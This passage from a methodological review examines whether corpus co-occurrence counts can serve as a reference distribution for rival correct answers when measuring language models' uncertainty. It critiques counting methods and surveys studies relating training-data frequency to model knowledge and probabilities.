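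The robustness check in which Tomov and colleagues treat p* as unknown uses a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible p*. It has one parameter αᵢ per answer. They start with αᵢ = 1, which makes all possible distributions equally likely, and add the counts:

αᵢ = 1 + γnᵢ

With γ = 1, every passage counts once. Writing α₀ for the sum of the parameters, the average value of p* for each answer is αᵢ/α₀. The epistemic uncertainty is now the average KL divergence over all the possible p*, which works out as

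E[KL(p* || p)] = Σ (αᵢ/α₀) [ψ(αᵢ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1) − ln pᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for answer i, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The formula therefore gives almost the same result as the ordinary KL divergence when counts are large, but not when they are small. For example, if two answers have counts of 3 and 1, a model that predicts (0.75, 0.25) matches the observed proportions exactly and has an ordinary KL divergence of 0. Its expected KL divergence under the Dirichlet distribution is 0.09, because the true p* could easily differ from those proportions.

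They try values of γ from 1 to 100. With γ = 100, the counts of 3 and 1 are weighted as 300 and 100, and the expected KL divergence falls to about 0.001. They allow larger values because the small counts would otherwise leave p* too close to uniform and disconnected from the model's predictions. Larger values seem to be a change in the wrong direction, because clustered passages carry less information than independent draws, which calls for a γ below 1 (0.4 in the clustered *Frozen* example). Even γ = 1, the most cautious setting they try, overstates how much information clustered passages carry. However, the uncertainty measures they test do slightly worse at γ = 1 than when p* is treated as exact, so a smaller γ might not help those measures.

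The Dirichlet distribution also models only chance variation, not errors caused by a forgotten answer, a bad keyword or a check that favours one answer over another.

### RedPajama and the Pile

To find out whether another corpus would give a different p*, Tomov and colleagues repeat the counts on two larger collections.

The counts for RedPajama-V1 come from infini-gram, a search engine that can count strings in trillions of tokens within seconds. Each query counts how often the keyword and the answer occur within 100 tokens of each other. The engine's tokenizer treats a word differently when a space precedes it, so the total is the sum of four queries, which cover the keyword and the answer each with and without a preceding space. Limited access to the documents made it impossible to check whether the passages state the fact.

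Very common words cause a further problem because, when a search term has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram estimates the count from a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation warns that this can produce a count of zero even for a simple pair like "birds" and "oil". For example, if a keyword occurs in 5 million documents, infini-gram examines 1% of them. An answer that occurs near the keyword in 40 of the 5 million has about a two-thirds chance of a zero count, and the question would then be discarded.

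For the Pile, they count entities instead of strings. The program DBpedia Spotlight identifies the people, places and works in each question and answer and links each to a database entry. They then use an existing list of the entities in the Pile to look up how often the question and answer entities occur in the same document. This handles different names for the same thing, but the program often finds no entity in a question or an answer, and they have to discard the question. Again, they don't check that the document states the fact.

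The table gives the number of questions, the average count and the average entropy of p*, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

| Corpus | MAQA*: questions | Count | Entropy | AmbigQA*: questions | Count | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 468 | 115 ± 179 | 1.11 ± 0.44 | 2,553 | 56 ± 105 | 0.64 ± 0.33 |
| RedPajama-V1 | 470 | 143,067 ± 1,234,462 | 0.99 ± 0.44 | 2,331 | 1,220,813 ± 29,688,718 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
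| The Pile | 120 | 46,282 ± 138,910 | 0.97 ± 0.44 | 861 | 19,882 ± 55,441 | 0.60 ± 0.33 |

The RedPajama averages are a poor guide to a typical question. For AmbigQA* the standard deviation is 24 times the mean, so a few enormous counts must account for most of the mean. The entropies are more informative. Their average is 0.12 lower with RedPajama than with Wikipedia in both datasets, so the answers look less evenly spread. Part of this difference may come from the different sets of questions, and the cap on Wikipedia passages also makes answers look more equal than they are. Whatever the cause, the measured ambiguity of the questions depends somewhat on the corpus.

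To compare the distributions question by question, Tomov and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With m as the average of two distributions p and q, it is

JS(p || q) = ½ [KL(p || m) + KL(q || m)]

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. On MAQA*, it averages 0.05 between Wikipedia and RedPajama, 0.06 between Wikipedia and the Pile, and 0.07 between RedPajama and the Pile. On AmbigQA*, the corresponding averages are 0.07, 0.09 and 0.10. The paper describes the divergences as negligibly small in most cases.

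These divergences are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. If one corpus gave Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33, and another gave the reverse, the divergence would be only 0.06. As a rough benchmark, two distributions chosen at random, with every split equally likely, have an average divergence of 0.10 over two answers and 0.15 over four. (These figures use natural logarithms, like the entropies.) The MAQA* averages are far below the benchmark for four answers, so the corpora do agree there. On AmbigQA*, where many questions have only two or three answers, the agreement is modest, and between RedPajama and the Pile it may be little better than chance.

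Tomov and colleagues find that the divergence is near zero for most questions and large for a few, so p* may be stable for most questions but unreliable for the rest. It would be useful to identify the unstable questions, since one could then drop them.

The three corpora are also not independent. RedPajama and the Pile both include Wikipedia. The indexed Wikipedia has about 4.2 billion words (65 million passages of about 65 words each), so a single copy would make up less than 1% of RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens and between 1% and 2% of the Pile's 383 billion. But both collections also contain a lot of text from the web, where people copy and paraphrase Wikipedia, and those copies may make up most of the text about an obscure subject.

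Even perfect agreement between independent corpora would show that the measurement is reliable, not valid, because all three counts could share the same errors. They use the same answer lists, so an answer missing from a list is missing from all three counts. Two of the counts are also made without the entailment check, so they could agree because the same names are common in every corpus, whether or not the passages answer the question.

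### Is co-occurrence a good sign of a fact?

Without a check, the counts depend on the assumption that a text mentioning two things together usually states the relevant connection between them. Tomov and colleagues support this assumption with *T-REx* (2018), a study by Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues that matched 11 million facts from the Wikidata database with sentences in the introductions of Wikipedia articles. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "David Bowie, occupation, singer".

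The simplest of Elsahar and colleagues' three methods takes every pair of entities in a sentence and assumes that the sentence expresses whatever relation Wikidata records between them. A stricter method also requires the sentence to name the relation. A third assumes that every sentence in a paragraph is about the subject of the article, even if the sentence doesn't name that subject. At least five people judged each of 2,600 matches between sentences and relations. The simplest method was right 88% of the time, the stricter method 95.7%, and the third 97.8%. The third method's result supports the decision to let article titles count in the Wikipedia search.

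The average of 88% conceals large differences between relations:

| Relation | Accuracy of simple co-occurrence |
|---|---|
| Date of birth | 1.00 |
| Member of sports team | 1.00 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.91 |
| Spouse | 0.75 |
| Capital | 0.40 |
| Shares border with | 0.14 |

A sentence that contains a person and their date of birth is usually saying when they were born, but writers mention two neighbouring countries together for many reasons. Elsahar and colleagues give the example of "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland", which mentions a country and its capital without stating that Dublin is the capital. The figures for individual relations may be based on few matches, and the judges disagreed most about borders, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. *FactNet* (2026), a later project that links facts to text, also notes that the matching in T-REx is sometimes wrong in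 sentences with several entities.

The low accuracies matter most for p* if they differ between rival answers. For example, a question might ask for one country bordering Germany. Texts mention France and Germany together because of wars, treaties and football, while a larger share of the texts that mention Luxembourg and Germany might be about geography. If 1,000 passages contained the first pair and 14% were about the border, while 100 contained the second and 40% were, the ratio of raw counts would be 10 to 1, but the ratio of passages about the border would be 140 to 40, or 3.5 to 1. Elsahar and colleagues did not measure such differences. They also looked at sentences, whereas the Wikipedia passages are paragraphs and the RedPajama window is 100 tokens, so two names have more room to occur together by accident.

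Their study also tested only facts already recorded as true in Wikidata, so it doesn't measure how often two things occur together when no such fact exists. This limit matters less here because p* covers only answers that annotators judged correct. But p* does require knowing how many statements of a fact co-occurrence misses, which the study leaves open.

### What corpus search can count now

Some weaknesses in the RedPajama counts come from settings that users can now change. infini-gram accepts windows of up to 1,000 tokens and samples of up to 500,000 documents, ten times the limits that Tomov and colleagues used. Its documentation describes how to retrieve documents that match a pair of terms. One could then run the entailment check on a random sample of matches for each answer and use the results to correct the full counts. Its largest collection is the training text of the open model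 OLMo 2, with 4.6 trillion tokens.

Newer training corpora take time to become searchable. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) note in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* that infini-gram could not query OLMo 3's training data.

Storage used to be a major obstacle to searching more text, since infini-gram's index is several times as large as the corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the corpus by using a compressed index that had mostly been used for searching DNA. They indexed 46 terabytes of text. The collections listed in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* now come to about 83 terabytes, including seven monthly snapshots of the web from 2025. But infini-gram mini counts only exact matches of a single string, including capitalisation, and cannot search for two terms that occur near each other.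 It could count the sentence "Metformin is a medication for type 2 diabetes" across all that text, but not other wordings of the same fact.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) helps find the different ways people state a fact. It searches a corpus of more than a trillion tokens for phrases similar in meaning to the query, and in its main experiments it returned the 20 closest patterns. Turning these matches into a count still requires choosing a similarity threshold, and a looser threshold may add more false matches for one answer than for another.

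Other researchers have improved the counting of entities. *LMEnt* (2025) labels the entities in a training corpus using Wikipedia's hyperlinks and automatic entity linking, among other methods. Compared with several kinds of string search, looking up these labels found more correct mentions for between 66% and 80% of the entities. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) takes a simpler approach to names, adding up the counts for variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". It also counts entities and their co-occurrences up to each saved stage of a model's training, so researchers can compare what the model had learned by then with the data it had been trained on.

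## Does corpus frequency predict what a model knows?

Language models answer questions about common facts more accurately than questions about rare ones. This result holds across studies with different models, corpora and ways of counting, and it is the main empirical support for the frequentist assumption. But nearly all of these studies compare accuracy across different questions, whereas the assumption is about rival answers to the same question.

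### More documents, more correct answers

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the documents in a training corpus that mention both a question's subject and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the names with DBpedia Spotlight, the program that Tomov and colleagues later used for their counts in the Pile. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues then tested models with public training data on trivia questions and real Google queries.

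Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are just harder by looking at how well human annotators did on the Google queries. The annotators showed the opposite trend to the models, with the highest accuracy on the rarest facts. The comparison is a little unfair, because the annotators could read the relevant Wikipedia text and the models could not. The result suggests that questions about rare facts are not badly written, but they could still be harder to answer from memory.

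The second check in "Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" is much stronger than the first. It compares two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one trained on a web corpus called C4 and the other on C4 without any of the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did far worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge. But the experiment compares all of a question's documents with none of them, so it doesn't show whether twice as many documents make an answer twice as probable.

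The counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 trivia questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Such errors matter little when comparing counts that range from 1 to 100,000, but they could easily reverse the order of two rival answers whose counts differ by a factor of two.

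Another possible explanation is that models favour common names, which are often correct. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, found that the correct options in science exams tend to be more common in text than the wrong ones. A student who ignored the question and always chose the option most common in Wikipedia would score up to 9.0% above random guessing. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy also correlates with how often the answer occurs on its own, but this correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A preference for common names therefore can't explain the whole pattern, at least for open-ended questions.

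Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used an easier-to-obtain measure of frequency, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. They generated 14,000 questions from Wikidata facts of 16 types, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and tested ten models. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and whether the model was right ranged from about 0.1 for a small model to about 0.4 for the best version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It also varied by type of fact, with almost no trend for questions about countries because models did well even on obscure subjects, probably by guessing from the name.

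Page views of the subject can't directly support the frequentist assumption, because different answers to the same question share a subject. For example, *Frozen* has the same number of page views whether the answer is Elsa or Anna.

### Correlations of 0.4 and 0.93

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a much stronger link in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They tested the open model OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in its training corpus, Dolma, that contain both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. The correlation appeared early in training, reaching 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens.

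The 0.93 correlation almost certainly describes groups of facts with similar counts, not individual facts, although the paper doesn't state this explicitly. If the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve, their correlation with right-or-wrong answers can't exceed about 0.80, even if the model gets every fact above some threshold right and every fact below it wrong. Liu and colleagues looked for the best such threshold in each language, and it correctly predicted only 60% to 84% of the outcomes.

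Grouping questions can make a correlation much higher. Suppose a model answers 25% of questions correctly when there are 10 relevant documents, 35% when there are 100, 45% when there are 1,000 and 55% when there are 10,000, with equally many questions in each group. Across the four groups, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the count is exactly 1. Across individual questions it is only 0.23, because most of the variation in correctness is between questions in the same group. Mallen and colleagues report correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 for individual questions, so their results don't conflict with the 0.93.

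Frequency can predict a model's average accuracy well but still be a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact. In English, the best threshold, 108 documents, predicted 82% of the outcomes. This is only slightly better than always predicting success, because the model answers about 80% of the English questions correctly. In Spanish, the best threshold predicted only 60%. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to transfer between languages, since a model can learn a fact from English text and recall it in Spanish.

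Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied models' internal representations instead. A model represents each name as a list of numbers, or vector. For some relations, such as a country and its largest city, a single linear formula converts the subject's vector into a good approximation of the answer's. They tested each formula by using it to edit the subject's vector and recording how often the model switched to the intended answer. Across relations, this success rate correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times that subjects and answers occurred together. The formulas worked consistently well once that average reached about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

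Models can also know facts whose frequencies are far below these thresholds. OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. A linear formula worked for only 44% of these pairs.

Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse, using a statistical predictor to estimate the counts from the model's accuracy and its log-probability for the correct answer. They fitted the predictor on one model and tested it on another. Its estimate of how often a subject and answer occurred together was within a factor of ten for 66% of pairs on GPT-J and 60% on OLMo. Always guessing the average count achieved 57% and 67%, so the probabilities carried very little information about the counts.

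This is consistent with the frequentist assumption. If models divided probability in exact proportion to the counts, two rival answers found in 3 and 1 documents would get the same probabilities as two found in 3,000 and 1,000. An answer's probability would depend only on its share of the total count, not on how large the total is.

The widest comparison across models is in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which measured the average log-probability that 22 open models assign to the tokens of a name when no question precedes it. Its rank correlation with Wikipedia page views averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.85 for the largest. The models therefore tend to assign higher probability to popular names even without a question. To infer an answer distribution from this, we would need to know how much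 of the preference remains after the model reads a question.

One test of models used multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was more popular than the right one. On one set of these questions, choosing a popular option had an average rank correlation of −0.86 with being correct. Most of this correlation comes from the test's design, because when the right option is always the least popular of four, a model that chose at random would get about −0.77.

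### Comparing probabilities with counts

Accuracy measures only whether a model's answer is right. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades et al., 2024) comes closer to testing the frequentist assumption by comparing a model's probabilities with frequencies in its training text. It mainly uses the Pythia models, which are open and were trained on the Pile.

They first build a table of phrase pairs, each with one phrase from a question and one from its answer. To find related phrases, they use a separate model to convert each phrase into a vector, and keep pairs whose vectors point in similar directions. They then search the Pile and discard pairs that never occur in the same document. Every question phrase is n words long. For TriviaQA, the answer phrase is always the whole answer, since answers are usually short.

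From this table they define what they call a task-gram language model. For a question phrase s and an answer phrase a, it gives the probability

P(a | s) = C(s, a) / C(s)

where C(s, a) is the number of documents that contain both phrases and C(s) is the number of occurrences of s. If a phrase occurs 200 times and 50 documents contain it together with the answer, the probability is 0.25. The phrases can be far apart in the document.

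Wang and colleagues compare this with the language model's own probability for the same answer, given an instruction and the question. They define distributional memorization as the Spearman correlation ρ between the two sets of values over all the phrase pairs found in the test questions:

Mem = ρ(log P(a | s), log P_model(a | s))

A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values. It is 1 if both lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The logarithms make no difference, because they leave the order unchanged.

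On TriviaQA, distributional memorization is above 0.35. One paragraph of the paper gives this value for three-word phrases and a value below 0.25 for five-word phrases, but the next paragraph gives the higher value for five-word phrases. A later comparison with another test suggests that the first version is correct. Either way, the correlation is moderate. At 0.35, the order of the frequencies accounts for about 12% of the variation in the order of the probabilities.

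Translation scores rise with the number of matching phrase pairs in the Pile, as accuracy does on TriviaQA. But the model's probabilities have no statistically significant correlation with the task-gram probabilities, and larger models produce more phrase pairs that never occur in the training text. A model can therefore do better where relevant text is plentiful without reproducing the frequencies in that text.

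Correlations with phrase frequencies also don't always grow as models improve. On questions from the academic exam MMLU that mostly need factual knowledge, distributional memorization is above 0.25 but falls as models get larger. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked a related measure during the training of Pythia models. Its correlation with the models' TriviaQA probabilities rose and then levelled off or fell slightly, while most of the gain in TriviaQA accuracy came later. The measure uses the words just before each token, and 72% of the time it relies on four tokens or fewer, so its correlation could level off even if models kept moving closer to the document counts.

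To look for a causal link, Wang and colleagues estimate how much individual documents influence an answer. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters increase the loss fastest. They compute one gradient for predicting the answer within a training document and another for predicting it after the question. Then they multiply the two and add up the results over saved stages of training:

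Influence = Σ ∇L(answer in the document) · ∇L(answer after the question)

If the gradients for the document and the question point the same way, a training step that makes the answer more probable in the document also makes it more probable after the question. With 50 documents for each test example, those containing both phrases had more influence than those containing only the answer. The influence was greatest for TriviaQA and smallest for translation. This supports counting co-occurrences rather than answers alone. However, the method estimates the effect of one document on one answer, and a thousand documents may not have a thousand times that effect. Documents about a rival answer also have an effect.

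Another experiment is a problem for any fixed p*. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the instruction that precedes the TriviaQA questions, aiming for phrases that are either common or rare in the training text. OLMo-7B answered 36.4% of the questions correctly with the common wording and 29.8% with the rare one, although both instructions ask for a word or a short phrase. The rewording doesn't affect how often each answer occurs with the subject. If it changes the model's answers, it must also change the model's probabilities, so at most one of the two sets of probabilities can match the counts.

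### Do models choose an answer because it is common?

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, asked whether models use frequency as a shortcut. They tested older BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word, on sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in ____." They considered three shortcuts: repeating the answer from an identical sentence in the training text, choosing the answer that most often occurs with the wording, whoever the subject is, and choosing the answer that most often occurs with the subject, whatever the wording says.

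Retraining 32 models on altered text would have cost too much, so they estimated the effects from existing data. For the last shortcut, they took the answer that shares the most sentences with a subject and the next most common one, and calculated how much more often the model predicts the first. They also adjusted for the number of shared sentences, c, using a standard formula from causal inference:

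P(predicted | do(most common)) = Σ P(predicted | most common, c) · P(c)

Here "do" means we imagine making the answer the most common one, rather than just observing that it is. The effect is the difference between this probability and the corresponding one for an answer that is not the most common. The study includes sentences in which the usual answer would be wrong, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___", to separate the shortcut from real knowledge. One model in the study's examples still answers "France".

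The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Model | Identical sentence | Most common with the wording | Most common with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| MultiBERTs (average of 25) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 5.4 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

Co-occurrence with the subject has the largest effect in every model here except RoBERTa. The effect varies widely around its average. In the MultiBERTs, it is about 58 points for capitals and only 2 for places of birth. All these estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the counts and the predictions, which Elazar and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption.

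This study comes closest of those here to comparing rival answers because it holds the subject and wording fixed, but it records only the model's top prediction. In one example, the web browser Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256, and the model predicts that Safari is a product of Apple. Probabilities proportional to these counts would be 0.51 for Apple and 0.49 for Google, but the model would make the same prediction if it gave Apple 0.99.

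The results are also a problem for p* if it is meant to be the learner's distribution. Tomov and colleagues count only the Wikipedia passages that state the fact and discard those where the terms merely co-occur. If co-occurrence alone influences models, as it seems to influence BERT, the discarded passages also affect the model's answer. Discarding them may then make p* a worse prediction of what a model learns from the text, even though it makes p* a better record of what the text asserts.

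### Learning that two names go together

A model can even use co-occurrence to answer correctly without having learned a fact it can use. For *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 countries, their capitals and an animal that each capital is famous for. They trained existing models further on plain statements of these facts, each worded in ten ways. Google's Gemma 7B then correctly answered every simple question, such as which animal the city of Copperton is famous for.

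Accuracy was much lower on other questions about the same facts. It was 53.1% with four animals to choose from, and 36.2% on questions that combine two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. The models had learned that the names of a country and its capital go together, but little about how the two are related. They gave a capital's name nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not".

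Zhang and colleagues got better results with text that stated the facts indirectly. For example, one sentence gives each of several cities a colour, and another gives the colour of the country's capital. Every city in the passage then appears with the country equally often, so a co-occurrence count would support them all equally and not identify the capital. Gemma's accuracy on the two-fact questions rose to 81.2%, although its accuracy on simple questions fell to 95.0%.

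The direction of a statement matters as well. After training on plain statements, Gemma could name the animal for every city, but it could name the city for only 49.9% of the animals. Other researchers have found the same weakness, which they call the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Co-occurrence counts ignore this order. Suppose 100 passages introduce *Frozen* and then name Elsa as one of its princesses, while another 100 introduce Anna and then name the film she is from. The counts are equal, but the Elsa passages give a model much more relevant training for naming a princess in *Frozen*.

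These experiments added a few facts to already trained models. Common facts usually appear in many more forms in pre-training data, so the gap between co-occurrence and knowledge is probably smaller in pre-training.

### From different questions to rival answers

None of the correlations above measures how a model divides its probability among several correct answers. The distributional memorization score for TriviaQA can't measure this because each question has only one recorded answer. On such questions, epistemic uncertainty depends only on the model's probability for that answer. If we ignore other wordings of the answer, the correlation of 0.35 therefore means that this uncertainty tends to be lower when the fact is more common.

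This is evidence that models are worse at rare facts, but it doesn't show that low probabilities for rare answers are right. If a model gives Anna less probability than Elsa because she appears less often in its training data, the difference could be the same kind of error that makes it miss obscure trivia. Under the frequentist assumption, the difference would accurately reflect the true distribution.

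Adding a second correct answer to each question doesn't solve the problem if researchers still score only one answer. In the invented example below, each question has two correct answers and a question phrase that occurs 1,000 times. The researchers record the model's probability for the first answer only.

| Question | Documents (first, second) | p* | Model's probabilities | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
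| A | 100, 50 | (2/3, 1/3) | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.51 |
| B | 200, 100 | (2/3, 1/3) | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.29 |
| C | 400, 200 | (2/3, 1/3) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.14 |

The task-gram probabilities of the first answers are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and the model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Both lists have the same order, so distributional memorization is a perfect 1, even though in every question the model prefers the answer that is half as common.

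Conversely, a model that gave the two answers probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 in every question would match p* exactly, but the correlation would be undefined. Its probability for the first answer would never change, so there would be no order to compare.

The same gap affects comparisons between corpora. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to trivia questions in five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across the corpora. Most of these questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Over such a wide range, the counts can correlate strongly even if the corpora differ on which of two princesses from the same film appears more often.

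There is also no particular reason to think that the probabilities of rival answers to one question follow the accuracy curve. For BLOOM, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents. If rival answers followed the same curve, answers with 10,000 and 1,000 documents might get probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45, whereas p* would give them 0.91 and 0.09. The evidence from different questions is compatible with both. To find out which is closer to the model's own distribution, researchers have to measure its probability for each correct answer to the same question.

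## Do a model's probabilities match the frequencies of rival answers?

Take a question with two correct answers, a and b, that occur n(a) and n(b) times in the corpus. If p(a) and p(b) are the model's probabilities, a simple way to describe its response to the counts is

ln [p(a) / p(b)] = β ln [n(a) / n(b)]

Each probability is proportional to the count raised to the power β. When β is 1, the probabilities are proportional to the counts, as the frequentist assumption requires if p* is the learner's distribution. A β above 1 sharpens the distribution, so the more common answer gets more than its proportional share, and a β between 0 and 1 flattens it. When β is 0, the counts make no difference, and when β is negative, the rarer answer gets the higher probability.

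For the two princesses in *Frozen*, with 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, the formula gives:

| β | Elsa | Anna | KL divergence from p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.58 |

A low KL divergence is weak evidence of proportionality here, because a model whose probabilities did not depend on the counts would still score 0.06. The divergence is large only when the model's distribution is much sharper than the corpus distribution.

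β is just an illustrative device, and there is no reason to expect a model to have the same β for every question. A single pair of answers can't test the formula, since any two probabilities fit some value of β. The value also means little when the counts are close. The fire triangle has 31 passages for heat and 32 for fuel, so a model that gives heat 0.4 and fuel 0.3 would have a β of −9.

A real test would compare the log ratio of the model's probabilities with the log ratio of the corpus counts for many pairs of answers, and fit a line with slope β. The scatter around the line would matter as much as the slope, because with a slope of 1 and a lot of scatter, the counts would be right on average but a poor reference for any particular question. Noise in the counts would also make the slope too small. If a third of the variance in the measured log count ratios were noise, a model whose probabilities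 were exactly proportional to the true frequencies would appear to have a β of 0.67 instead of 1.

Tomov and colleagues have the counts and model probabilities for such a test, but they report KL divergences, not a slope. The experiments that come closest to measuring β use either single-word frequencies or artificial training data.

### Sampling settings change β

Sampling at temperature T raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For one-token answers, this divides β by T. A perfectly proportional model would therefore seem to have a β of 2 at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 it would output Elsa every time. Longer answers follow this rule only roughly, because the rescaling happens separately at each token.

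Tomov and colleagues sample with each model's default settings to test the models under realistic conditions. These settings differ between models and can include a cut-off for unlikely tokens. With a top-p cut-off of 0.9, the software keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%, so a model that assigns Elsa a probability of 0.92 would never output Anna. Part of any difference between two models could therefore come from their settings rather than from what they learned.

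Their printed formula for the model's distribution may sharpen it further. It weights each sampled answer by its probability, but probable answers also turn up more often in the sample, so probability counts twice. If each answer has only one wording, the expected total for an answer with probability p is proportional to p². A model that gave Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33 would then get a measured distribution of 0.81 and 0.19, as if β were 2. The code avoids this problem if it merges repeated answers before adding up the probabilities.

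### Naming a tree

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compared word frequencies with the choices of 105 models from more than 20 developers. Parikh gave each model 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", asked for one-word replies, and repeated each request eight times at a requested temperature of 1. The replies varied far less than the number of correct options would suggest. Oak made up 95% of the trees and carrot 92% of the vegetables. Even "Pick a word", which allows any English word, produced "serendipity" 46% of the time.

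Word frequency explains little of this. For each category, Parikh took every answer that any model gave and calculated the share each would have if a model chose among them in proportion to their frequency in text. The answer the models gave most often would have an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%.

A large β could turn 12% into 63%, but it can't explain which answers are most popular. Raising frequencies to a positive power leaves their order unchanged, so the most frequent word would be the most popular answer in every category. It was in only 14 of 96. By Parikh's figures, "potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", but only 4 of 828 replies were "potato". Fitting that pair would require a β of about −4.7. Still, the more frequent words in a category tended to be more popular answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.30.

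The census doesn't test the frequentist assumption directly, because it uses the frequencies of single words, not co-occurrence counts. Many recipes mention potatoes without calling them vegetables, so a count of passages that support calling each one a vegetable might well favour carrots.

Words with several meanings add further errors. Parikh argues that they make the frequency explanation look better than it is, but they can also make it look worse. "Saw" is far more common than "hammer", mainly because it is also the past tense of "see". If any model answered "saw" when asked to name a tool, frequency matching would wrongly predict that "saw" is the dominant answer.

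Most of the 105 models have also had post-training (any training after pre-training), and they run under different conditions. When Parikh repeated the test at a requested temperature of 0, the replies of 47 models stayed as varied as before, so their providers probably ignore the setting. Of 25 models with optional reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning switched on. The 63% therefore applies to models as people use them and is weak evidence of what pre-training alone produces.

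One comparison in the census is hard to reconcile with any reference distribution that depends only on the facts. Asked to name a gemstone, the models said diamond 30% of the time, sapphire 27%, ruby 21% and emerald 14%. When Parikh asked an earlier set of 44 models to name a precious stone, they said diamond 88% of the time. Co-occurrence counts would probably change with the keyword too, but it is hard to believe they would change this much.

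### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Researchers who write their own training text know exactly how often each answer occurs in it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

Equal counts can't reveal β, because the logarithm of their ratio is 0. They can reveal whether anything besides frequency matters, which we can represent by adding a constant to the formula:

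ln [p(a) / p(b)] = α + β ln [n(a) / n(b)]

If only frequency matters, α is 0 and two equally common answers get the same probability.

In one version of the experiment, the wrong solutions contained random errors. Each problem had about 12 possible wrong solutions on average, of which only one appeared in the training text. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability against all of them together:

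share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)]

A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score exactly 50%. The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the correct solution. Smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they gave some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training. In a related test where the training text contained no errors, the smallest model still gave such solutions about a third of the probability.

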